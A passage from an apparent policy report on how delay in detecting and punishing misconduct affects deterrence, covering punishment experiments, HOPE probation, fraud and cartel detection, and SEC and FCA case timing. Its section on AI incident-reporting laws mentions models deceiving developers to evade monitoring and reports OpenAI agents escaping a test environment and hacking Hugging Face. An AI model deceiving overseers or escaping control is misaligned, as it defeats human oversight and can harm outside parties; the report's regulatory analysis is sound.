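The two middle groups received their punishment at the same time and differed only in when they learned the result, yet they cheated at almost the same rate, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. The slowest group had both the uncertainty and the longest total delay. No group waited five rounds for a punishment it already knew about, so the experiment can't show whether the long delay was enough by itself. Buckenmaier and colleagues recommend combining delay with uncertainty, but their discussion also suggests that the delay alone was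 probably responsible.

Other research offers some support for the idea of dread. In *Dreading delayed punishment*, Jaynes and Wilson (2022) asked young adults about hypothetical sanctions and found that they strongly preferred to get them over with at once. The preference was weaker for financial sanctions, so dread is a less convincing reason to expect late fines to deter. In *When punishment strikes late*, Waichman and Stenzel (2019) ran an experiment in which group members could punish one another, but each punishment took effect five rounds later. The delayed punishment still greatly increased cooperation, although it was efficient only if players could clearly connect it with their past behaviour.

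In the card game, the delays lasted minutes at most, since a whole session took about 45 minutes. Everyone also received their money at the end, so delaying a fine did not reduce its cost. This helps separate the psychological effect of waiting from ordinary discounting, but it makes the game a poor model of a company whose fine is years away.

### Hawaii's HOPE programme

In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, began to punish probation violations quickly but mildly. Under ordinary probation, officers often let violations accumulate for months before a judge imposed a long prison term. In Alm's programme, Hawaii Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), the judge first warned probationers that every violation would have consequences. They took about six random drug tests a month instead of one scheduled test. A violation led to a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and typically to a few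 days in jail. Officers could report a violation on a two-page form, and the average hearing took less than seven minutes.

An early evaluation, Hawken and Kleiman's *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009), found that police arrested pilot participants less than half as often as similar offenders on routine probation. The programme cost about $1,400 more per participant per year but saved more than $6,000 in imprisonment costs. By 2015, 28 states had started HOPE or a similar programme.

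Dušek and Traxler point out that HOPE, which supporters often treat as evidence for swift punishment, changed the certainty, severity and swiftness of punishment all at once. It also included a formal warning and compulsory treatment for people who repeatedly failed drug tests. To isolate the effect of swiftness, a trial would need to give two groups the same warnings, tests and jail terms, but hold hearings after three days for one group and, say, three months for the other.

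A larger trial failed to reproduce the main benefits. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. Police rearrested 40 percent of the HOPE group and 44 percent of the ordinary probation group, courts reconvicted 28 and 26 percent, and judges revoked probation for 25 and 22 percent. Lattimore and colleagues concluded that HOPE did not reduce reoffending, and it cost more because participants spent more time in jail and residential treatment. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department programme-review website, also reports significantly more new convictions per person in the HOPE group (0.50, against 0.3).

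HOPE did improve some of the behaviour that officers monitored closely. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018), 30 percent of HOPE participants missed a meeting with their probation officer, compared with 44 percent of the others. HOPE participants were also more likely to pay their fees and fines, and had fewer positive results in drug tests that the researchers ran themselves.

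The results may have been disappointing because ordinary probation was already working fairly well in some places. In two of the sites, judges revoked probation for only 9 and 13 percent of the comparison group, and in one site officers could already impose short jail stays themselves. Poor implementation probably wasn't the cause. Lattimore and colleagues judged it good to excellent, although the sites struggled to hold hearings within three days and held about three-quarters of them within a week. Alm objected that the trial tested a version of HOPE centred on sanctions, when HOPE was meant to support a strong programme of rehabilitation.

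Lattimore and colleagues describe mixed results from other studies. A longer follow-up in Hawaii found no significant difference in the share of people facing new charges (42 percent under HOPE, 47 percent otherwise), but judges revoked probation about half as often under HOPE. A randomized trial of a similar programme in Delaware found no reduction in drug use or crime. Washington State sent fewer people back to prison after adopting another version, but it legalized marijuana during the same period. Because these programmes also changed several things at once, their failures are as hard to interpret as HOPE's early success, but they suggest that faster punishment does not guarantee less crime.

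### What carries over to companies

In *Nudging Businesses to Pay Their Taxes*, Gillitzer and Sinning (2018) tested how the timing of reminder letters affects businesses with overdue taxes. Working with the Australian Taxation Office, they randomly assigned 4,787 overdue tax debts to receive a reminder 12, 19 or 27 days after the deadline, or no reminder during the seven-week trial. By the end, businesses had made payments on more than three-quarters of the debts in each reminder group, compared with just over half in the group without reminders. The date of the letter made no difference to this final share, but earlier letters brought earlier responses, as with the speeding tickets.

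These letters were reminders rather than sanctions, and the businesses had a history of paying on time. More than 90 percent had an annual turnover below A$2 million. For debts of A$7,500 or more, the letters had no detectable effect, because most of those businesses paid anyway. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a large company would behave once it has decided to contest a penalty.

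The speeding data also include company-owned cars. Dušek and Traxler found that delay reduced prompt payment slightly more among private owners, while very quick tickets increased it slightly more among companies. But these findings concern $40 fines for individual drivers' speeding, and may not apply to a company's decisions about its main product.

The length of the delay is a more serious obstacle. Almost all the waits in Říčany were under 100 days, and the 4.6 years used in the earlier examples is about 17 times that. A driver who gets a ticket after three months can still change how they drive, but after several years the managers who approved a company's conduct may no longer be there to learn from the fine.

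Companies also learn about enforcement in stages, and usually know about an investigation long before they have to pay anything. In Říčany, by contrast, one letter told the driver about the offence, the working cameras and the fine. If offenders respond mainly to learning that they are being watched, opening a case could change a company's conduct even if the fine comes much later. But a long investigation might also convince the company that the authority is too weak to finish it, much as late tickets seem to have discouraged prompt payment. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

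Most of this research concerns specific deterrence, the effect of a sanction on the person who receives it. A slow system could still weaken general deterrence, the effect on everyone else who might offend. The card game tests this most directly, but only over minutes. Dušek and Traxler cite two studies of real courts. One, by Pellegrina, linked slower courts to more crime across Italian regions, though high crime can also slow courts by overloading them. The other, by Dušek, found that a Czech reform shortening criminal procedure had only weak effects on burglary and embezzlement.

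The mechanical benefit is the finding most likely to apply to companies, because it doesn't depend on how people feel about waiting. But if a company can continue a practice while it appeals, the benefit begins only when an order takes effect, not when the authority announces its decision.

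## How long misconduct stays hidden and what reveals it sooner

Authorities can't stop misconduct until someone notices it. That delay is hard to measure because official records cover only detected cases. Researchers have estimated how much corporate fraud stays hidden. They have also estimated how long hidden price-fixing cartels last, but not how many there are.

### What the fall of Arthur Andersen revealed

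*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud escapes notice in normal times, using the sudden scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients after the Enron scandal. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001, when the accounting scandal broke at Enron, an energy company and one of its clients. Andersen collapsed soon afterwards, and its clients had to hire new auditors, who were afraid of missing another Enron. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for the next scandal.

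A fraud enters the records only if a company commits it and somebody catches it, so for any group of companies

share caught = share committing fraud × chance of detection

Researchers can observe only the left-hand side. But suppose two groups commit fraud equally often, and one of them is under such close scrutiny that all its frauds come to light. Dividing one group's equation by the other's then cancels the unknown share committing fraud, which leaves

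normal chance of detection = share caught in the ordinary group ÷ share caught in the scrutinized group

The scrutinized group was 353 former Andersen clients, and the ordinary group was 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Dyck and colleagues counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their published totals imply that 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4 percent) and 117 of the other companies (4.9 percent) had to restate their accounts for more than clerical errors. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection rate of 34 percent.

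| Measure of misconduct | Cases in both groups | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud revealed through auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |

The best estimate, 33 percent, combines the top two rows, because new auditors were especially likely to find accounting problems. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 24 to 45 percent, so the true amount of fraud is between 2.2 and 4.1 times the amount detected. However, the auditor figure is based on only 21 cases, so much of the precision comes from restatements, which need not involve fraud.

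The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight indicators of fraud for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not look worse on any. They repeated the experiment for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups.

In the years after the scrutiny, former Andersen clients were caught for fraud no less often than other companies. This suggests that most of the extra frauds the scrutiny exposed would otherwise have stayed hidden, because if it had only exposed frauds sooner, fewer would have been left to find. The comparison is fairly weak evidence, though, because two of its three measures covered only about 50 cases each.

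The calculation also assumes that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, which is surely too optimistic. If it exposed only 80 percent of them, the normal detection rate would be 26 percent instead of 33, so one-third is better read as an upper limit. Any extra scrutiny of all companies after Enron would also make the estimate too high, because it would raise detection in the ordinary group above its normal rate.

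Dyck and colleagues estimate from these rates that 10 percent of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent. They use the word "fraud" loosely, since companies nearly always settle such cases without a finding of intent. Securities fraud seems to go undetected more often at smaller companies. Their detection rate was 29 percent, compared with 47 percent for large ones, probably because lawyers have less to gain from suing smaller companies.

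### How long detected frauds last

*Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation* (Black, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018) examines 191 cases in which the SEC alleged accounting fraud. The misstatements lasted 7.5 quarters on average, or nearly two years. Slightly more than half ended within six quarters, but the longest lasted 31, almost eight years. The sample leaves out banks and other financial companies, so it excludes schemes like Stanford's.

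These figures count the quarters for which a company published false accounts. That is not quite the same as detection lag, since a company might stop falsifying its accounts a year before anybody finds out. If the Andersen estimate is right, there are also at least two undetected frauds for every detected one, and nobody knows how long the undetected ones lasted. Black and colleagues think the same factors probably determine the duration of detected and undetected frauds, but they had no way to test this.

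### How long cartels last

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers instead of competing. The economist Joseph Harrington told Knowledge at Wharton that studies have found discovered cartels last five to eight years on average. *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels* (Zhou, 2011) reports an average of more than eight years for cartels the European Commission discovered between 1985 and 2011.

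Economists have disagreed about how these averages compare with the lives of undiscovered cartels. Some thought undiscovered cartels must last longer because no authority cuts them short. Others thought many short-lived cartels fall apart before anyone notices them. *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) models how cartels form, end and are discovered, and shows when each view is right.

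In the model, the same number of cartels form every year. Each year a cartel has a probability λ of collapsing by itself, and if it doesn't collapse, a probability ρ of being discovered and shut down. (Authorities may also discover a cartel that has just collapsed. The examples below give this the same probability, ρ.) The chance that a cartel dies in any year is therefore λ + ρ − λρ, and its average life in years is

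1 / (λ + ρ − λρ)

If both probabilities are 9 percent, 17.2 percent of cartels die each year and the average life is 5.8 years.

When these probabilities are the same for every cartel, discovered cartels have the same average duration as all cartels, even though discovery cuts cartels short. This is because the authorities find the same fraction of cartels at every age, so the ones they find are a representative sample.

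The average is misleading when cartels differ. In both examples below, half of new cartels are of one kind and half are of the other.

| Mix of cartels | Average life, all cartels | Average life, discovered cartels |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile (50% collapse each year) and stable (5%), all with a 10% chance of discovery | 4.4 years | 5.8 years |
| Careless (30% chance of discovery each year) and careful (2%), all with a 10% chance of collapse | 5.6 years | 3.7 years |

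In the mix of fragile and stable cartels, most fragile ones fall apart before anyone discovers them. The authorities find only 18 percent of them, compared with 69 percent of the stable ones, so the average duration of discovered cartels is longer than the average for all cartels. In the mix of careless and careful cartels, the authorities find 81 percent of the careless ones but only 17 percent of the careful ones, which last much longer. Discovered cartels therefore last less time on average than cartels as a whole.

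Real cartels presumably differ in both ways, and the two errors partly cancel out. Harrington and Wei fitted their model to 224 US cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. They concluded that the average for all cartels, discovered or not, was probably between 5.27 and 6.82 years.

That range is narrow, but it depends on assumptions about the cartels nobody found. Harrington and Wei assumed that the average cartel life is finite, which rules out distributions with too many cartels that almost never collapse or get detected. They also took the official starting dates as correct. An official date is usually the earliest for which there is evidence, or one negotiated with the defendants, so many cartels probably began earlier.

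Even if we knew the average life of a cartel exactly, we could not tell from it how many cartels escape detection. If 9 percent of cartels collapse each year and the authorities discover 9 percent, the average life is 5.8 years and the authorities eventually discover about half of all cartels. The average is the same if 16 percent collapse and the authorities discover only 1.4 percent, but they then eventually discover one in twelve.

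Bryant and Eckard's study of US cartels is often cited as showing that authorities catch about 15 percent of cartels a year. Harrington and Wei point out that the figure is the share that end each year for any reason, so the share caught could be far lower. The error matters for setting fines because, under the rule described earlier, the minimum deterrent fine is the annual illicit profit divided by the annual probability of detection. That comes to 6.7 times the annual profit if the probability is 15 percent, but 20 times if it is 5 percent.

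Average cartel durations also vary between countries. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* (2025) covers all 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority sanctioned between 1999 and 2022. They lasted four years on average, but about a fifth lasted less than three months, while cartels in cement, salt extraction and marine hoses lasted around twenty years. Without the very short ones, the average would be about five years, close to the American figure, so the lower Brazilian average is not good evidence that Brazil finds cartels sooner.

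### Who exposes fraud

Financial regulators expose few corporate frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 230 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. The SEC exposed 6 percent of those that outsiders revealed. The version published in 2010 covers 216 cases. The table combines the 2010 breakdown, as Black and colleagues quote it, with the median durations from the 2007 version.

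| Who exposed the fraud | Share of frauds (2010 version) | Median duration before exposure (2007 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 20.9 months |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 9.1 months, together with analysts |
| Financial analysts | 13.5% | 9.1 months, together with short sellers |
| News media | 13% | 21.0 months |
| Industry regulators | 13% | 13.3 months |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 14.7 months |

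Analysts and short sellers may catch the frauds that show up in published figures and leave the better-hidden ones to people inside the company, so analysts aren't necessarily twice as fast as employees. The frauds that the SEC exposed had also lasted a long time, with a median of 21.2 months.

Auditors and analysts may also help indirectly, by raising suspicions that lead others to act. Black and colleagues estimated the chance that a typical fraud in its sixth quarter would end in that quarter. It was 11.7 percent in an ordinary quarter and 17.2 percent in the last quarter of the financial year, when auditors examine the accounts. If the auditors added an explanatory note to their report, even an innocuous one about a change in accounting standards, the chance rose to 38.4 percent. The chance was 12.3 percent at companies that at least one analyst followed and 6.6 percent at the rest.

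These are correlations, and an auditor may add a note because the fraud is already becoming hard to hide. But the timing of the frauds also suggests that audits matter. More than half began in the first quarter of the financial year, when the next audit was furthest away, and these lasted over five quarters longer than the others.

### Paying people to come forward

Employees often know about a fraud long before anyone else, but they have good reasons to keep quiet. Dyck and colleagues (2007) found that 82 percent of the employee whistleblowers they could identify said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The whistleblower stayed anonymous in 45 percent of the cases that employees exposed.

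Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. Such rewards are most relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 46.7 percent of the frauds in healthcare but only 16.3 percent in other industries. The rewards did not seem to encourage baseless claims, since the share of frivolous suits was lower in healthcare than elsewhere.

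Legal protection without a reward had no such effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave new protections to employees who report fraud but offered them no money, and the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 20.7 to 15.6 percent after it passed. The drop doesn't show that the protections backfired, because the same law gave auditors and regulators stronger incentives to look for fraud, and they may have reached some cases before employees did.

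The comparison between industries has limits too, because healthcare differs in more than its rewards. Nurses or billing clerks may see more evidence of fraud than employees elsewhere. The figures also show who exposed the frauds, but not whether the rewards brought them to light sooner. A tip only helps if somebody acts on it, and the SEC received an insider's letter about Stanford's "massive Ponzi scheme" years before it sued.

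### Rewarding the first cartel member to confess

Competition authorities offer a different reward through leniency programmes, under which the first cartel member to confess can escape its fine while the others still have to pay. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first. The United States introduced such a programme in 1978, but companies rarely used it until the Justice Department revised it in 1993. Applications then came in immediately, according to Harrington's interview with Knowledge at Wharton, and more than 50 jurisdictions have probably adopted similar programmes.

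A rise in confessions doesn't prove that a programme works, because it could also mean that there are more cartels. The average life of discovered cartels can be misleading too, because a successful reform can at first raise it, as Harrington and Chang (2009) showed in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels*.

The mix of fragile and stable cartels in the earlier table shows why. Before the reform, discovered cartels last 5.8 years on average. Suppose the reform doubles the annual chance of discovery from 10 to 20 percent, and the fragile cartels break up at once because colluding is no longer worth the risk. The remaining stable cartels are 6.9 years old on average, so the average for discovered cartels rises from 5.8 to 6.9 years, even though there are fewer cartels and the authority is finding them faster. Over time, the higher chance of discovery shortens the lives of the stable cartels,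 and the average falls to 4.2 years. An official who judged the reform by its first few years might scrap it as it was starting to work.

Zhou looked for this pattern in Europe, where the Commission made immunity automatic in February 2002 for the first company to report a cartel not yet under investigation. Among 126 cartels discovered between 1985 and 2011, durations rose immediately after the reform, as the theory predicts. Two earlier studies, by Brenner and De, found no support for the theory, but Zhou argues that they failed to separate the short-run effect from the long-run one.

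The evidence for a later fall is weaker. Only five of the European cartels had formed after the reform, so Zhou added US data, which included 40 cartels formed after the American reform. But recently formed cartels can appear in such data only if somebody has already discovered them, so the long-lived ones are missing. Harrington and Wei ran into the same problem when they tried to apply their model to US cartels formed between 1985 and 2004. They found that the data contained almost no information about how long those cartels really lasted.

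### Reporting deadlines for AI developers

Confessions and tips depend on somebody choosing to speak. For AI, lawmakers have instead required developers to report certain incidents within a fixed time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. The clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, and four kinds of event count:

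- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly describes as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control over a model that results in death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

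Under SB 53, only deception by an AI system is reportable before anyone has been harmed. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gives an example of a reportable case, in which a system lies during routine testing about how well its safety controls are working.

New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline from January 2027, giving large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred.

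In the European Union's AI Act, "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the reporting deadline depends on the harm. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets specific deadlines for these reports and adds one for serious cybersecurity breaches.

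| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
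| EU code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | Developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

None of these reporting deadlines starts to run until the company knows, or has concluded, that something has gone wrong. If a fault harms users for eight months before the developer notices, replacing a 15-day deadline with a 72-hour one would save only 12 days. The deadlines are more useful when a developer learns of a danger early and would prefer to keep it quiet.

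A reporting law's definition of an incident can matter more than its deadline. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said that this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because the law counts loss of control only if it results in death or injury. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

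A developer may also fail to report an incident that clearly qualifies. SB 53 caps the penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation, little compared with the possible cost of a delayed product launch. The law therefore provides other ways for incidents to come to light. The Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports from the public, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of the bill.

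California's SB 53 gives employees some protection if they speak up, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The main protections cover only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who came across a cover-up might not qualify. Like Sarbanes-Oxley and unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of the penalty.

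No incident report under SB 53 is publicly known to have led to an order or a penalty yet. Outsiders can't easily check, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027, which should at least show whether developers are reporting anything.

California has also not settled what it will do with the reports it receives. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list sorting incident information by urgency as one of the design choices the state faces in putting the law into practice. They also argue that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

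## How long financial regulators take to bring and finish a case

The SEC has taken about two years on average to go from opening an investigation to filing a case. More than half the cases that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) closed in the year to March 2026 had been open for over four years. Both regulators say they are working to speed up, but their published figures make this hard to check.

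### From open file to filed case

When SEC staff learn of a possible violation, they can open a preliminary inquiry and then, if it looks worth pursuing, a full investigation. *Public Enforcement After Kokesh* (Velikonja, 2019) reports that staff opened 23,289 inquiries between October 1992 and July 2010 and closed 45 percent of them without opening a full investigation.

The SEC's average time from opening an investigation to filing the first action fell from 24.1 months in fiscal year 2016 to 22.8 months in fiscal year 2021, though not steadily. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019) reports an average of 25 months for fiscal year 2018, counted from the opening of an inquiry or investigation, against a target of 20. That year the SEC filed 49 percent of its first actions within two years of opening a file, against a target of 65 percent. In fiscal years 2007 to 2010,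 the yearly share ranged from 54 to 70 percent. The SEC stopped reporting these measures at agency level in 2018.

Cases vary widely in length. The SEC announced settled charges over Stable Road, a shell company set up to merge with a private business, seven months after the conduct. Skadden's *What 2021 Enforcement Results Say About SEC's Agenda* (2021) calls that a third of the typical length of an investigation. The SEC investigated Volkswagen for almost three and a half years before suing, and blamed the delay on the company's stonewalling and late responses. Foreign bribery investigations take more than four years on average, according to Velikonja.

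Internal checks take up some of this time. Before the SEC files a case, the staff must convince their immediate superiors, the head of enforcement, the heads of other relevant divisions and finally the politically appointed commissioners. Velikonja considers this review perhaps the most important protection for defendants, because a public accusation can damage a business whatever the outcome. But a slow investigation can also hurt a company, even if it is never charged, for instance by making it harder to raise money.

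A case often ends with its first filing. Velikonja examined 8,197 SEC actions from fiscal years 2010 to 2018, and in 45 percent of them the defendant settled during the investigation, so the SEC filed the charges and the settlement together. About half of the remaining defendants settled later. An early settlement reduces the adjudication lag to almost nothing, but the months of negotiation count towards the investigation lag. An agency that settled more cases before filing could therefore appear slower at investigating while finishing its cases sooner. Contested cases can last much longer, and the Stanford case took almost sixteen years to reach a final judgment.

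### Fewer cases since 2024

The SEC now brings far fewer cases. It brought between 583 and 862 enforcement actions a year from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, according to Huffman, Jindra and Johannesson's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture Of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026). In April, the SEC (2026) reported 456 actions for fiscal year 2025, of which 303 were "standalone" cases. The others include follow-up proceedings, such as those to bar a convicted fraudster from the industry. The total was down 22 percent from the year before and standalone cases 30 percent, according to Cooley. In November, the SEC (2026) reported a further fall in fiscal year 2026, to 348 actions and 235 standalone cases. Actions against public companies fell more steeply that year, by 71 percent, according to Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026).

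These case counts don't show whether the average case has become quicker. The SEC has less capacity than it did, having lost hundreds of enforcement employees over two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. The SEC says its previous leadership rushed out many cases before the presidential inauguration in January 2025, which would have left fewer for later. A government shutdown then held back filings in October and November 2025.

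The current leadership says it has returned to fraud cases, which it describes as "often requiring up to two or more years to manifest results". If that is right, many investigations that began in 2025 won't lead to a case until 2027 or later.

In fiscal year 2025, the SEC closed 1,095 matters without action, or 3.6 for every standalone case it filed. The SEC had never disclosed this number before, so nobody can tell whether it was unusually high. Closing weak matters gives the staff more time for the others, which might speed those up.

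A change in the mix of cases could make the SEC look faster than it is. Huffman and colleagues estimate that insider trading made up about 22 percent of SEC actions in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, compared with 5 percent over fiscal years 2018 to 2025. If insider trading investigations took 18 months and all others took 26, raising the share of insider trading from 5 to 22 percent would cut the average from 25.6 to 24.2 months without any investigation becoming faster. That 1.4-month drop is slightly more than the improvement the SEC recorded between 2016 and 2021.

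New technology might shorten cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) predicts that the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics will spot anomalies earlier and speed up document review. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI.) The law firm tells companies to expect more frequent document requests with shorter deadlines. Faster review would not help much where staff are waiting for a foreign authority, a reluctant witness or a vote of the commissioners.

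### Counting from the misconduct or its discovery

The SEC's average excludes the time before staff open a file. Velikonja found no data on how long it typically takes to detect a violation or then to open an investigation. Academic studies that measure from an earlier event, or to a later one, find longer times.

In one study of misstated accounts, the enforcement process lasted 4.6 years on average, the delay used in the earlier examples of late fines. The SEC's two-year average is consistent with this because it stops at the first filing. A single accounting fraud can lead to separate cases against the company, its managers and its auditors, and the last of these may end years after the first begins.

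The SEC publishes its accounting cases in a series of releases. On average, these have appeared 1,017 days, or about two years and nine months, after the public first learned of the misconduct. By then, investors have usually had plenty of time to sell their shares. Researchers who treat the release date as the date of discovery will overestimate by nearly three years how long frauds stay hidden.

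The false accounts in Black and colleagues' sample covered nearly two years on average. Adding the 1,017 days gives roughly 4.7 years from the first false accounts to the SEC's release. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different samples and leave out any gap between the last false accounts and their discovery.

An insider trading violation is easier to date because it happens at the time of the trade. Velikonja cites Michael Perino's calculation that the median time from violation to enforcement action is just over three years, though the SEC has sometimes sued within weeks. A suspicious trade just before a takeover announcement stands out in market records, but a less conspicuous one may go unnoticed until somebody connects the trader with the source of the information.

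### Why private lawsuits arrive first

In the United States, shareholders who have lost money can sue a company together in a class action, and they often do so within weeks of the first bad news. The median wait was 23 days from 1997 to 2017 and 11 days in 2018, according to Cornerstone Research figures that Velikonja cites.

Private lawyers file class actions before discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side has to hand over evidence. The SEC files only after it has taken testimony, collected documents and tested its legal theory. Filing a class action is therefore closer to opening an SEC investigation than to filing an SEC case, so the days private lawyers take to file aren't directly comparable with the years the SEC takes.

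Private lawsuits can't easily replace slow public enforcement. Velikonja notes that private lawyers and other authorities typically rely on the SEC's investigative work when they bring parallel cases. They already have good reasons to bring cases where the SEC has found something, so if the SEC did less, they would be unlikely to make up for it.

Filing quickly still gives private plaintiffs one advantage. It stops the limitation period, the time allowed for bringing a claim after a violation. The SEC has to do most of its work while that period is running.

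### When the SEC runs out of time

A general federal statute gives US agencies five years to seek a fine or other penalty, unless another law sets a different period. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the five years start on the date of the violation, even if the agency has no way of knowing about it. The time limit for private lawsuits typically starts when the victim discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Velikonja calls the reasoning in *Gabelli* a legal fiction because it treats the government as if it could discover every violation immediately.

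The SEC has five years from a violation to seek a fine, and the investigation takes up part of that time. If an investigation takes 22.8 months, the staff must detect the violation and open a file within about 37 months. If a foreign bribery investigation takes more than four years, they have less than a year.

*Gabelli* concerned fines, so the SEC could still demand older profits through disgorgement. In *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Supreme Court decided that disgorgement was also a penalty and therefore subject to the same five-year limit. Charles Kokesh, who had misappropriated $35 million from investors, could keep most of it. By 2019, SEC leaders estimated that the decision had cost the agency $1.1 billion in disgorgement. Velikonja thinks this estimate is almost certainly too high, because the SEC often doesn't collect from defendants who are bankrupt or otherwise unable to pay.

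In 37 percent of the 8,197 SEC cases that Velikonja studied, the agency alleged violations more than five years old. The share grew from less than 30 percent in 2010 to almost 50 percent in 2018. Insider trading and market manipulation cases usually fell within the five-year limit, while foreign bribery cases almost never did.

Many of the cases in the 37 percent also involved more recent violations, so the time limit would not have blocked all of them. The increase might have occurred because the SEC became slower or because it brought more cases about long-running schemes. The data also omit violations that the SEC never charged because it discovered them too late.

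Velikonja expected *Kokesh* to do only limited damage to deterrence, because nobody planning a fraud can count on going undetected for five years. But the incentives changed once a fraud had lasted that long. If it earned $1 million a year, the amount the SEC could recover under *Kokesh* levelled off at $5 million, because each further year of fraud added $1 million and put an older $1 million out of reach.

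Congress reversed part of this in January 2021. The SEC now has ten years to seek disgorgement for violations that involve intent or recklessness, and five years for others. Time the defendant spends outside the United States does not count toward these limits. Fines still have a five-year limit.

Suppose a deliberate fraud earned $1 million a year from 2016 to 2023, and the SEC sues at the start of 2027.

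| What the SEC can seek | Years of the fraud it can reach | Profits from those years |
|---|---|---|
| Disgorgement under *Kokesh* | 2022 and 2023 | $2 million |
| Disgorgement since the 2021 law | 2017 to 2023 | $7 million |
| Fines, before and since | 2022 and 2023 | $2 million |

The longer limitations period helps most with the cases that worried Velikonja, in which individuals run long frauds against ordinary investors. Large companies more often sign tolling agreements, which pause the limitations period during an investigation, because they hope to settle. A fraudster who expects to fight the case has little reason to sign one.

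A longer limitation period keeps a claim from expiring because of delay, but it doesn't make the authority faster, and it removes a deadline that might have encouraged staff to hurry. In the meantime, witnesses forget and companies delete records.

### The FCA's shrinking caseload

The FCA publishes more about the age of its cases than the SEC does. It calls each case an operation, which may involve several firms and people. It measures duration from the decision to open the operation until it closes the file, including any time in court. These figures cover much more of the process than the SEC's average, so the difference between them doesn't show that the FCA is slower.

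The table uses FCA data on the operations it closed in the last two financial years, which run from April to March.

| Time from opening to closing | Closed in 2024/25 | Closed in 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 9 (11%) | 7 (19%) |
| 2 to 4 years | 41 (51%) | 10 (28%) |
| 4 to 5 years | 9 (11%) | 4 (11%) |
| Over 5 years | 22 (27%) | 15 (42%) |
| Total | 81 | 36 |

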